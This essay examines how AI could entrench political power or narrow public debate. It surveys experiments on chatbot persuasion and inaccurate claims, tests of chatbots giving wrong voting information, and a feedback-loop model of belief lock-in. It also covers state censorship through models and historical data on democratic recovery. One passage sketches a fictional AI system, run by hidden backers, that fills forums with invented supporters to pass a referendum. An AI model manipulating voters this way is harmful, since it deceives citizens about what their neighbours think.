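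The AI's advantage in debate came mainly from how much it wrote. It replied with an average of 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than the coached debaters. The advantage might therefore be smaller in a spoken conversation, where people can't take in several hundred words at once.

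### Persuasion and accuracy

AIs were more persuasive when they made more factual claims. In the 2025 experiments, models told to argue with facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models simply told to be persuasive. Storytelling and appeals to moral values worked less well.

The same instruction made the models less accurate. When the newer version of GPT-4o concentrated on facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI combining all the most persuasive features would move opinions by about 16 points. Such an AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation and got 30% of them wrong, compared with an average of fewer than 6 claims, 16% of them wrong.

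The false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce many claims quickly may run short of accurate ones. If so, developers could make persuasive AI more truthful without making it much less persuasive. But their users would give them little reason to, because in the 2026 experiments people were hardly more likely to feel that a persuader had lied when more of the claims were false.

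Inaccuracy could also favour one side. In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, AI supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than AI supporting left-wing ones, although both were told to stick to the facts. Vargiu and Nai suggest that this reflects imbalances in what the models "know".

### From a paid experiment to an election

None of these experiments measured how people voted. The participants had agreed to take part, and those in Lin's study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). They focused on one side of an argument for several minutes. In a real campaign, many of the people a party wants to reach would never start a conversation with the AI, and those who did would also hear from the other party, their friends and the news.

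The effects also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in the 2026 experiments five to ten months later. The AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had become too small to detect. A conversation in the week before an election could therefore matter much more than one months earlier.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on reach. Suppose a campaign gets 2% of voters to have a long conversation with its chatbot, one in ten of them switches, as in Canada and Poland, and a third of those switches last until election day:

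share of votes changed = 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.33 ≈ 0.0007

That is 7 votes in 10,000, which would decide only an extremely close election, and a rival's chatbot might cancel it out. Suppose instead that half of all voters regularly use one general-purpose assistant that favours a candidate just as effectively. About 1.7% of votes would change, and since each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, the gap in a two-candidate race would move by more than 3 percentage points. The shares of voters reached are invented, and an assistant with a slight bias would probably persuade less in each conversation than a chatbot built to persuade. But people would talk to it far more often, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that differences in exposure usually matter more for mass persuasion than differences in persuasiveness. A popular assistant with a slight bias may therefore be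 more dangerous to an election than a campaign's own chatbot.

People might learn to discount what AI tells them, but labels alone do not seem to make them do so. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages moved support for policies by almost 10 points on average. Most readers believed the label, but it did not significantly change how much the messages persuaded them. Suspicion of bias has more effect. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting misconceptions about economics when people thought it was politically biased. Such suspicion gives people some protection against obvious propaganda, but it also means that a politician could weaken an accurate model's influence by accusing it of bias.

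### Wrong answers about voting

AI can affect an election without persuading anyone. Someone who gets the wrong registration deadline or polling place from a chatbot may lose their chance to vote. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC poll taken before the American midterms in November 2026, in which 21% of adults said they had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue.

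The NPR article *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) describes a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of their answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. The error rate was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that part of the test had used its interface for software developers, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it got similar results on the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers about elections.

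The test measured how often the chatbots gave wrong answers, but not how many voters acted on them. Better sources and more careful checks could fix many of these mistakes. It would be harder to deal with an assistant whose owner wanted some voters to get the date wrong.

### Whether AI models all give similar answers

Public debate needs different ideas as well as people who are free to choose between them. If a thousand columnists ask the same model for an angle on a new tax, each may get a sensible suggestion, but readers may end up with only a few distinct arguments. Switching models would not help much if competing models gave similar answers.

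*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) examined how models respond to open-ended requests, which have many good answers. In its best-known example, it reported that the models' metaphors involving time fell into just two clusters. It described this sameness as a long-term threat to human creativity and concluded that developers would need to change how they train models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-examined three of the study's main results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). They sorted the metaphors by what each compared time to and analysed the answers in several other ways, and every method contradicted the study's claim that the metaphors formed only two clusters. They also objected that the study measured sameness by comparing answers to one request with answers to unrelated requests. Two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either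 resembles a soup recipe, even if their writers have nothing else in common.

Some extra similarity remained after Schaeffer and colleagues allowed for this, so the original claim may be partly right. But they found that rewording a request reliably produced more varied answers, without new training. They leave open whether the "hivemind" is real. To settle how much AI narrows debate, researchers would also need to know how varied people's answers are without AI, and how often users ask for an alternative to the first suggestion.

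### Scientists who use AI

Science provides a better record of how people use AI, because researchers publish their work. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature* later accepted, analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model classified the papers by their titles and abstracts, and identified about 311,000 (0.75%) that used AI. Its classifications agreed well with those of human experts.

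Individual scientists seem to benefit from using AI. Those who used it published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not and received almost five times as many citations. Junior researchers who used it led a project 1.4 years sooner. The advantage in papers and citations remained when Hao and colleagues compared people who had started their careers in similar positions, so it may not be due only to ambitious scientists being more likely to take up new tools.

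Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics with software that places each paper at a point in an abstract space, with papers on similar subjects close together. They then took batches of papers and measured the distance across the area each batch covered. Batches of AI papers covered a range 4.63% narrower than batches of other papers, and the range was narrower in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of some 200 smaller fields. AI papers also led to 22% less engagement among scientists. The researchers conclude that AI currently does more to automate established fields than to open new ones.

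A topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding explained almost nothing about whether scientists used AI on it, but the amount of available data mattered a great deal. This fits how AI works, since a model that predicts the shapes of proteins needs many known shapes to learn from. A biologist choosing between a well-documented family of proteins and an obscure organism can publish sooner by studying the proteins. If thousands of biologists make that choice, each does well but the obscure organism goes unstudied.

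The result is weaker evidence about science as a whole. Papers that share any method might cluster together, because no method suits every problem. The measure also describes how spread out a batch of papers is, not the range of topics that all papers cover. Fewer than one paper in a hundred used AI, so the others could have kept the overall range just as wide. Scientists who publish three times as many papers might even cover more topics in total. Most of the data also predate the spread of large language models, for which the results are still preliminary.

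*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) argues that, in theory, AI's overall effect on scientific creativity could be positive or negative. AI may make it easier to search near existing knowledge while discouraging searches further away. Any resulting narrowing need not last, because people can fix the shortage of data that limits AI's use on a topic. A government that wanted more variety could pay for measurements in neglected fields.

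### How a belief could harden

A narrowing of views could reinforce itself if AI learned from people whose views it had already influenced. Suppose a man believes, on weak evidence, that cold weather causes colds, and he and many other users say so to a chatbot. The developer trains the next version on those conversations and on users' ratings of its answers, and the new version is slightly more likely to agree. When the man asks it about colds, he takes its agreement as an independent expert's view, although it partly reflects his own opinion and those of people like him. He becomes more certain and writes more confidently next time, which adds slightly stronger support for his belief to the next round of training.

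Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, turned this loop into a mathematical model. One AI system and a number of people all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Everyone keeps making measurements, which contain random errors. Each person combines their own measurements with the AI's estimate, and the AI combines its measurements with everyone's estimates. Nobody realises that the AI's estimate already contains their own, so they count the same evidence twice, and then again on every later round. Whether the group finds the truth depends on this quantity:

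strength of the loop = number of people × AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI

A trust of 1 means giving someone else's estimate the full weight its stated reliability implies, and a trust of 0.1 means giving it a tenth of that weight. Everyone eventually reaches the right answer if the strength of the loop is 1 or less, but above 1 the group becomes confident of a wrong answer and never corrects it.

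With 100 people and a trust of 0.11 in both directions, the strength is 100 × 0.11 × 0.11 = 1.21. Each trip round the loop multiplies the weight of old evidence in the AI's estimate by 1.21. After ten rounds that evidence counts almost seven times as much as at the start, and after fifty about 14,000 times. New measurements arrive at a steady rate, so the old evidence outweighs them, and random errors in the earliest measurements determine what everyone believes.

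A chatbot with millions of users would seem to need very little trust from each to cross this threshold, though Qiu and colleagues point out that people and systems tend to give each individual less weight as a group grows. The model also assumes that people never discover the double counting and never talk to one another. The loop would be weaker if the AI could learn some facts without relying on human opinion, or if users checked its claims. A collapsed bridge would soon expose a false belief about bridge-building, but there might never be such decisive evidence against a false belief about what children owe their parents.

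### Simulations and usage data

Qiu and colleagues tested whether the loop could work in ordinary language by simulating 100 people with a small OpenAI model. Each simulated person held an opinion on a question from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline would be good for young people. In each round, another copy of the model, playing a trusted authority, read everyone's opinions and announced a summary, and the simulated people then updated their views. On all four questions, the group moved towards agreement on a position near one end of the range. In one run, the group began split between two camps and was almost unanimous after 200 rounds.

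The simulation shows that the process can happen in words as well as in equations, but it is weak evidence of how real people would behave. The simulated people had instructions to trust the authority to a set degree, received no new facts, and all ran on the same model. Real users also argue with their families, read other sources and sometimes enjoy disagreeing with a chatbot.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations between 167,000 people and versions of ChatGPT over a year. They sorted the ideas in users' messages into a tree, from general to specific, and measured how far apart two randomly chosen ideas were. They focused on ideas about morality, politics and religion. If the loop exists, the variety of ideas should fall faster after a new version arrives, because that version has learned from more recent human writing.

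The results were mixed. The variety of these ideas fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using the cheaper GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes in the data. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six versions of the analysis pointed to a loss of variety, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

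A new version could also change what people write about for other reasons. If it became better at programming or at one kind of storytelling, people might use it more for that. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. The messages also show what people discussed with a chatbot, which may differ from what they believe. A better test would randomly assign users to a chatbot that either was or was not trained on recent conversations, and compare their opinions months later. AI companies are in the best position to run this test.

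Even a strong result would not establish lock-in, because a year of data can show that variety fell but not whether it would recover if people changed how they trained or used AI.

### Who decides what models will say

The developer of a widely used model has to choose how it behaves. The developer selects the texts the model learns from, tells human or AI raters which answers to prefer, and can add hidden instructions to each conversation or filters that block certain replies. Most people want some of this, for example to stop a model from helping to make a bomb. But a developer can use the same methods to make a model avoid a political topic or treat one side of a dispute as common sense.

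Hackenburg and colleagues warn that this could give great influence to the companies that supply AI, even if everyone had equal access to it. Two rival campaigns might use the same model, but its maker would decide which positions it could argue for. Even reasonable restrictions could have drawbacks. A company worried about wrong answers on polling places might make its chatbot refuse all questions about elections, which would prevent errors but leave some voters without help.

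Governments can make these choices for companies. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. A democratic government could have a similar effect less openly by threatening to withhold contracts from companies whose models criticised it.

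Censorship through a model can be harder to notice than older kinds. Someone who finds a web page blocked knows that something is being withheld. But if a model gives a fluent history of a country that leaves out a massacre, a reader who has never heard of the massacre has no reason to ask about it. If students and journalists write with the model's help, the same gap will appear in their work, and later models may learn from it. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) considers another possibility, that people might avoid sensitive questions if the state can monitor their conversations with AI.

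Competition offers some protection. A reader can put the same question to models from different companies and countries, and models that people can download and run themselves are hard to control once they have spread. The protection would be weak if a government allowed only approved models, or if people chose models whose answers matched their existing views. It also depends on the models differing on the point in question, and several models trained on the same incomplete record could share the same gap even if nobody had censored them. A society that deliberately chose its AI advisers' values and then kept those advisers from changing would be even harder to correct.

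### How AI could improve inquiry and democracy

AI can also make inquiry faster and more open. Hao and colleagues mention AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures without costly laboratory work and contributed to a 2024 Nobel Prize. They also mention AI that helps control fusion reactions and automated laboratories that let chemists run many more experiments. Faster discovery could expose mistaken beliefs sooner, which might justify a somewhat narrower range of topics. Faster discovery would help less with moral and political questions, which experiments alone cannot settle.

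The economist Lionel Page thinks that AI could shift power towards citizens by making it easy to check what politicians say. Someone watching a debate could ask an AI whether the evidence supports a minister's claim and whether the minister said the opposite last year. Page cites an experiment with about 3,000 people in which using AI to look into political questions improved their knowledge and made them better at telling true information from false. The gains were about as large as those from an ordinary internet search, so AI's main benefit may be for people who would not have taken the time to search.

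People can also use AI to monitor politicians directly. In 2016, Brazilian activists started *Operação Serenata de Amor*, whose software, Rosie, looks for suspicious expense claims by members of parliament and publishes the results. Page argues that such benefits depend on AI that serves each user's own interests, and on market competition and openness that leave AI companies little central influence over its content. A chatbot that checks every politician except its owner's friends would be worse than a human fact-checker with the same bias, because many more people would rely on it.

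More participation could also do harm if AI made it too easy. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), the political scientist David Altman discusses direct democracy, in which citizens can propose a law and put it to a public vote. He regards such votes as useful "safety valves" when elected politicians ignore the public. Until now, campaigners have had to draft the law, recruit volunteers and collect signatures to force a vote, which takes time and requires many people to care about the issue. AI could do much of this work in days.

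Altman imagines a European country in 2029 where an AI system, paid for by hidden backers, detects widespread anxiety about immigration and drafts an initiative for mass deportations. It organises signature gathering and fills online forums with invented mothers, soldiers and factory workers who support the measure, which passes with 58% of the vote. Every voter is real and the count is honest, but many people have judged their neighbours' views from these invented posts. Altman calls this future "Automated Plebiscites" and contrasts it with "Augmented Deliberation", in which AI supports discussion without replacing it.

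The scenario is fictional and assumes that the opposition has no AI of its own and that no journalist exposes the fake supporters in time. Altman's proposals include watermarks on AI-generated content, AI platforms run in the public interest, and independent audits. The labelling experiment suggests that telling readers AI wrote a message would not make its arguments less persuasive. Watermarks could still help by revealing that one system had written ten thousand supposedly independent messages, since a reader may find an argument convincing and still want to know how many people hold that view.

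## Whether such losses can be reversed

The best evidence on how hard these losses would be to reverse comes from political history, because many countries have lost democracy and a good number have regained it.

### How often countries recover

V-Dem's researchers call a substantial loss of democratic qualities "autocratisation", whether it happens in a democracy or makes an existing autocracy harsher. Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024), in *When Autocratization is Reversed*, counted how many of these declines ended in a recovery. They used V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1 and rates elections, voting rights, and the freedoms of speech and association. A decline counts if it totals at least 0.10. It becomes a "turnaround" if a rise of at least 0.10 begins within five years after the decline stops.

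Of the 204 declines in democracy that ended between 1900 and 2022, 98 (48%) were reversed. The share was 42% before the mid-1990s and 70% afterwards. About 93% of the reversals brought the country back to roughly its old level of democracy or higher. Nord (2025) later extended the count to 2023 and found 102 recoveries from 198 declines, or 52%.

The recent figure of 70% (32 recoveries from 46 declines) may be too high, because it leaves out 40 declines that were still under way in 2022. If none of those 40 recovered, the share would be 37%. The five-year rule, however, lowers the figure by excluding slow recoveries. Argentina's armed forces seized power in 1966 and again in 1976, and each time ruled for about seven years. Only the first case counts as a turnaround, because the second recovery began six years after the decline had stopped.

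In a 2025 policy brief for V-Dem, Marina Nord and Staffan Lindberg looked only at the 99 declines that began in democracies. Democracy broke down in about 80% of them, but in 46% of the 99 cases the country recovered after a breakdown. In the successful cases, the decline stopped after about four years on average, and the country had reversed it after about six. No democracy had regained its former level after a decline that lasted more than ten years, with the possible exception of Bolivia, whose recovery was unfinished. Hungary will test this pattern, since its decline began around 2009 and Viktor Orbán did not lose power until 2026.

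Kaufman (2025) points out that many other episodes of backsliding never end in the collapse of democracy. V-Dem's figure of 80% covers only declines of at least 0.10, so it probably leaves out many declines that voters or courts stopped early.

### Whether recoveries last

Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, argue that these figures overstate democratic recovery. They examined the 68 turnarounds up to 2022 that returned a country to about its earlier level of democracy. In 36 of them, the country was not a democracy at either the start or the end, so it recovered only to a milder autocracy.

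They then checked whether each country that returned to democracy kept its new level for five years, allowing a fall of no more than 0.05 on the index. About 82% of the recoveries before 1994 passed this test. Since then only Mali and Malawi have passed, and both stopped being democracies in the sixth year. The article's figures for recoveries after 1994 are slightly inconsistent. It counts 21 but gives the success rate as 10.5%, which is two out of 19. Five of the 21 were too recent to judge, and two out of the other 16 would be 12.5%. On any of these counts, close to nine in ten recoveries failed.

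Both groups of researchers use the same data, but Nord and her colleagues ask whether a country recovers, while Bianchi and colleagues ask whether the recovery lasts. The second test is strict, because a country can fail it after a fall of 0.06, which is too small to count as autocratisation under V-Dem's rules, and can fail it while remaining a democracy throughout. But strictness alone doesn't explain the large change since 1994, because the same test was applied to the earlier recoveries.

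Bianchi and colleagues give three reasons why recent recoveries have been fragile. The old government's laws and appointees remain in place. The parties that replace it often find its extra powers useful. And foreign governments now spend less money and apply less pressure to support democracy, while China, Russia and others offer an alternative.

Poland shows how an old government's appointees can hinder its successor. The Law and Justice party filled the Constitutional Tribunal with loyalists after 2015 and lost its majority in 2023. The tribunal then obstructed the new government's attempt to make public broadcasting independent, and President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the old government, tried to block bills to reform the tribunal. The new government could follow the rules and wait years for these officials to leave, or break the rules to remove them and weaken the rule of law it wanted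 to restore. Zambia illustrates the second reason. Hakainde Hichilema, whom the previous president had imprisoned, won the 2021 election and decriminalised criticism of the president. His government later obstructed opposition parties and passed an intrusive cybercrime law.

A new government might also inherit AI systems that its predecessor had trained to decide who gets a licence, a benefit or a police visit. Unlike judges, these systems have no security of tenure, so a government with the technical staff and the legal right to replace them could do so quickly. But replacing them could take longer than waiting for a judge to retire if the supplier sided with the old government or if no one else understood the systems.

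Fragile recovery is bad for the people concerned, but it is not evidence of lock-in. Between 1930 and 1974, Argentina went through five turnarounds, and neither democrats nor generals could make their victories last. Bianchi and colleagues fear a worse pattern, in which each authoritarian episode leaves a country less able to recover from the next. They present this as a possibility, and a few decades of data from such different countries cannot yet confirm it.

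### What ended earlier regimes

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* divides the causes of past state collapses into four groups: foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technologies that favour new values, and internal rebellion. A regime that wanted to last indefinitely would need protection against all four.

#### Foreign intervention and example

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes were bound to be short-lived or whether that was luck. By "totalitarian" he means governments that tried to remake human nature through terror and total control, unlike ordinary dictatorships, which have often lasted a long time. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, but Caplan thinks Hitler could have ruled for life with a less aggressive foreign policy,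 since he faced no serious opposition at home. Conquest also ended the Aztec empire, which fell to Spanish invaders and their local allies after about a century.

Other countries can also undermine a regime by example. Senior Soviet officials travelled abroad, saw that people elsewhere were richer and happier, and lost faith in their own system. A regime can prevent this by closing its borders, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but it then stops learning from the rest of the world and falls behind countries that might one day overthrow it. Caplan concludes that totalitarian rule would be most stable if it covered the whole world, or if a few totalitarian states divided the world between them, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Nobody would then see a better society abroad, and no state would need to keep up with a freer one.

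AI could remove this cause by giving one power control of the world or by making defence unbeatable. It might also weaken Caplan's dilemma without doing either. A closed country falls behind because it has to do all its own research with a frightened population. If AI did the research, the country could stay closed and still make progress, although its neighbours would also have AI and could trade ideas with one another.

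#### Death and succession

Caplan considers succession the main weakness of the communist regimes. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died. Nikita Khrushchev then freed most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers and admitted that Stalin had been a tyrant, and Deng Xiaoping returned most Chinese farming to private hands. By the 1980s, the Soviet leadership was running out of reliable veterans of Stalin's time. It chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms got out of control. In Caplan's view, the system fell because later leaders were unwilling to keep inflicting the suffering needed to maintain it. He argues that it had not become unworkable, since it had been most secure when its leaders were starving millions of people.

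*When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016) reports on a study by Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor of all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still in place at the end of the following year in 87% of cases, compared with 43% when a leader left in some other way. This seems to contradict Caplan, but the study measures whether regimes survive, and he is interested in whether they become less cruel, which may happen even if they survive. Stalin's death counts as a case of stability because the Soviet regime outlived him by 38 years, even though the killing fell sharply soon after he died.

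To remove this cause, AI would have to keep the leader alive or find successors who would never soften. Caplan suggested that brain scans or genetic tests might one day keep people with secret doubts out of the ruling party. An AI trained to imitate the founder would be a more direct solution. Neither method would protect a leader from colleagues who wanted the job.

#### New technology and ideas

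Inventions have changed which values do well. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more willing to accept hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Japan suppressed guns almost completely while it was isolated, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Caplan notes that some critics think Orwell misjudged technology, because photocopiers and fax machines helped people in the Soviet bloc learn about the outside world and organise resistance.

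New technology would stop threatening those in power only if inventors ran out of important things to invent, or if one group became so dominant that no invention could help a weaker one overtake it. At first, AI would increase the threat. If it compressed decades of invention into a few years, rulers would face more upheaval in one term of office than their predecessors faced in a lifetime. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect this to give rulers a strong motive to build stable institutions, to keep their power and stay alive. It would also give everyone else more chances to displace them, so lock-in might be both most tempting and hardest to achieve in the early years after AGI.

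#### Internal revolt

Some revolts succeed because the army or police start them or stand aside, and loyal AI soldiers and officials would prevent these. Others succeed even though the regime's forces fight back, but a large enough advantage in weapons would prevent those too. AI surveillance might add less to a regime's security than people expect. Caplan argues that after Stalin the Soviet government kept the country afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. In his account, doubters at the top of the party ended totalitarian rule, and a camera in every home would not have exposed them.

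Even if AI removed all four causes, a few others would remain. The people in command could change their minds, as Khrushchev and Gorbachev did, or fight over who controls the AI systems. Those systems could share a flaw that nobody notices until it causes a failure. In the very long run, the institution might meet a stronger alien civilisation, and it would eventually use up the energy within its reach. A regime with a single immortal ruler and no human staff would have only one person who could change their mind, but it would also depend most heavily on AI working as intended.

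Caplan gave a 5% probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. His conditional estimates show which causes he thought mattered most. If cheap genetic tests for personality become available, his estimate falls to 3% if parents control their use and rises to 10% if governments do. His estimate is 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and 25% if it falls to one. He admitted that these figures involve guesswork. He also doubted that any country could keep a breakthrough in AI to itself for long enough to take over the world, so someone who disagrees with him about that should expect a higher figure.

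### How yearly risks add up

A regime's hazard rate is the chance that it ends in a given year, provided that it has lasted until then. If the rate stays the same, then:

chance of lasting t years = (1 − hazard rate)^t

A regime with a 5% chance of collapsing each year has a 0.6% chance of lasting a century. If the yearly risk falls to 0.1%, the chance of lasting a century rises to about 90%. A regime that makes its yearly risk small enough can therefore outlive everyone who remembers the time before it, even if it never becomes invulnerable.

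When an autocratic regime falls, another may replace it, so the loss of democracy can outlast the regime that caused it. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) collected data on the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010, and report that about half of all regime changes replaced one autocracy with another. Suppose that every autocracy in a country has a 5% chance of falling each year, but that only half of the falls lead to democracy. The chance that democracy replaces autocracy in a given year is then 2.5%, and the chance that the country goes a century without democracy is 8%, compared with 0.6% if every fall led to democracy.

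Hazard rates also help to explain a disagreement about immortal dictators. Anders Sandberg described his statistical model of political leaders in *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). The most authoritarian leaders ruled for about 12 years on average, and without ageing they would have ruled four years longer. A new dictator has many enemies and a high risk of losing power. The risk falls as rivals disappear, stays fairly low for a while and then slowly rises, partly because of age. Sandberg found that few dictators die at home in bed, because most fall to the dangerous people around them.

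Caplan put the chance that an immortal Stalin would still be ruling Russia at 80%. Stalin had then been dead for 65 years, so this implies only about a 0.3% chance of losing power each year. An average rule of 16 years implies a yearly chance of about 6%, which would give Stalin a less than 2% chance of still being in power.

Caplan and Sandberg could both be right, because Stalin was not an average dictator. A researcher on personalist rule, interviewed in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023), says that after about 20 years in office, death becomes the main way such leaders leave power. Ending ageing would therefore matter mainly for the most entrenched dictators. A participant in the EA Forum discussion of *Against immortality* similarly objected to Sandberg's average. They argued that if 2% of dictators could work out how to hold a country for a thousand years, those dictators would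 matter more than all the others, and existing data would be unlikely to reveal them.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime that could protect itself for only ten years might still last much longer. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill imagines world government leaders who are very likely to stay in power for a decade. They use that decade to secure another 20 years in power, then use those 20 years to secure the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The idea implies that the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology for permanent rule.

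Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also think stability could grow in stages, which would make it easier to start. The founders would not have to commit all the resources at once or have all the technology at the start. They would not even have to agree yet on what to preserve, because they could first secure their own position and settle the rest over the following centuries.

Whether this works depends on how the risk changes over time. The table compares three assumptions, each starting with a 10% chance of losing power in the first ten years. In the first column, the risk stays at 10% per decade. In the second, each period is twice as long as the last, and the risk is 10% per period. In the third, the periods also double in length, but the risk halves each time, to 5%, then 2.5% and so on.

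| Years since the start | 10% risk every ten years | 10% risk in each longer period | Risk halves in each longer period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 48% | 73% | 83% |
| 1,270 | about 1 in 650,000 | 48% | 81% |
| 1.3 million | practically zero | 17% | 81% |
| 1.3 billion | practically zero | 6% | 81% |

Longer periods help a regime last much longer, but they are not enough to make its rule permanent. A regime has some chance of lasting for ever only if its chances of failure, added up over all future periods, reach a finite total. If each period is twice as long as the last but still carries a 10% chance of failure, the yearly risk halves each time, yet the total grows without limit and the chance of survival falls towards zero. The total stays below 20% if the chance of failure starts at 10% and halves each period, and survival then levels off near 81%.

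In the third column, the yearly risk has to be about 1 in 430 billion by the seventeenth period, which lasts about 655,000 years. Error correction can reduce the risk from random faults that quickly, but nobody has shown that a regime could do the same with the risk from quarrels among its leaders or from a flaw that all its AI systems share. Permanent rule becomes impossible if one such risk stops falling.

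However, a tyranny with a 48% chance of surviving for more than a thousand years, as in the second column, would be a catastrophe even if it were certain to fall eventually. The argument that such rule would not last is therefore much stronger over millions of years than over the next few centuries.

Older regimes seem less likely to fall, as Sandberg's model and V-Dem's ten-year pattern both suggest, but this supports MacAskill less than it appears to, because the fragile regimes may have fallen early. Suppose that half of all regimes are fragile, with a 20% chance of falling each year, and half are sturdy, with a 2% chance. The average risk is 11% at first. After ten years most of the fragile regimes have fallen, and the average risk among the survivors is about 4%, although no regime has become safer. To show that rulers can use their time in power to make their regimes more secure, researchers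 would have to follow individual regimes and measure what the rulers did with that time.

MacAskill's own historical example is hopeful. He suggests that if the United States goes on to shape the world after AGI, America's founders may have set off such a process by writing liberal values into a constitution that has lasted more than two centuries. They did not do this by steadily reducing the chance of change, since the constitution allows amendments and the country has fought a civil war over some of those values.

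### How democracy, equality and open inquiry compare

Democracy has the best record of recovery. Countries that regained it usually did so within about six years, though some, such as Chile after Pinochet, took much longer. Recovery required opponents who could organise, a court or election authority that was still independent, and officials who obeyed the result. Automating government threatens the last of these most directly, so the record may be a poor guide to recovery in a state that no longer needs its officials' consent.

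Lost equality takes longer to restore by peaceful means. In the earlier example, a fortune grew by 4% a year in an economy growing by 2%. If the government took 4% of that fortune every year, it would take about 32 years to halve relative to the economy. Wars and revolutions have worked much faster, but they caused terrible suffering. The obstacle is political, because a government could pass the tax in a week, but the owners could try to have it repealed at each of eight or more elections. A large gap in wealth can therefore be reversed peacefully only while people without wealth have enough political power to keep a policy in place for a generation.

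Open inquiry can return quickly when people remember what they were not allowed to say. Khrushchev's government allowed Alexander Solzhenitsyn to publish some of his work within a decade of Stalin's death. In sixteenth-century England, Mary I burned Protestants, and a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Catholic Mass. The official religion changed with the monarch, but both faiths survived. Some suppression has been permanent, however. MacAskill describes the crusade that Pope Innocent III launched in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe.

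Whether a loss of open inquiry can be reversed seems to depend on whether anyone still holds the forbidden view, or can at least find it. Digital archives make the complete loss of an idea less likely than it was in 1350. But they would not help people who had no reason to search them, such as those in the imagined society that took its morals from its grandparents' AI advisers. Nobody has evidence on how long such a society would take to reconsider those morals.

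Democracy, equality and open inquiry each help people repair losses of the other two. If a society could protect only one, there would be a good case for open inquiry, because without it people might not notice that they had lost the others. But inquiry alone cannot remove a government. Many Soviet citizens knew what was wrong with theirs but could not vote it out.

### Signs that a loss is becoming hard to undo

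How long a decline has lasted is the simplest sign of whether it can be reversed. V-Dem's evidence suggests that recovery is common for roughly one election cycle and very rare after ten years. The order in which institutions weaken is also informative. *How Autocratization Unfolds* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2025) studied 63 episodes of democratic decline and found that checks between branches of government tend to weaken first, then the media and civil society, and then elections. V-Dem's policy brief puts the media and civil society first. In both orders, elections weaken late, so clean voting is weak evidence that a country is safe, and the loss of an independent election authority is a late warning.

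The most useful test of whether automated government can be reversed would be for a ministry to run its essential services for a week without its AI systems, or with a rival supplier's. If the staff no longer knew how, or if only the ruling party's technicians could change the system's instructions, a new government could not control the ministry it inherited. In the army, the equivalent sign is the share of the force that could act on an order with no human in a position to refuse it.

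A falling hazard rate should also have visible signs. Governments that can still lose power regularly suffer small defeats, such as a lost court case, a leaked document, a minister who resigns in protest or a bill that fails. If these become rare although the government is no more popular or competent than before, the people around it have probably lost the ability to resist. Term limits matter for the same reason. According to Jacob Nyrup, the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. He attributes the stable age of democratic leaders to regular turnover, and is testing whether dictators are older because of better medicine or a firmer hold on power.

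In the economy, one could check how many of the richest families were already among the richest a generation ago, and whether a government that promised to tax them did so and survived the next election. In public debate, one could check whether leaders hear bad news and act on it. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and Caplan points out that people under totalitarian rule are afraid to report problems because warning of a disaster comes close to dissent. A society in which officials still publish embarrassing figures, and sometimes drop a policy because of them, can find and correct mistakes it does not yet know about.

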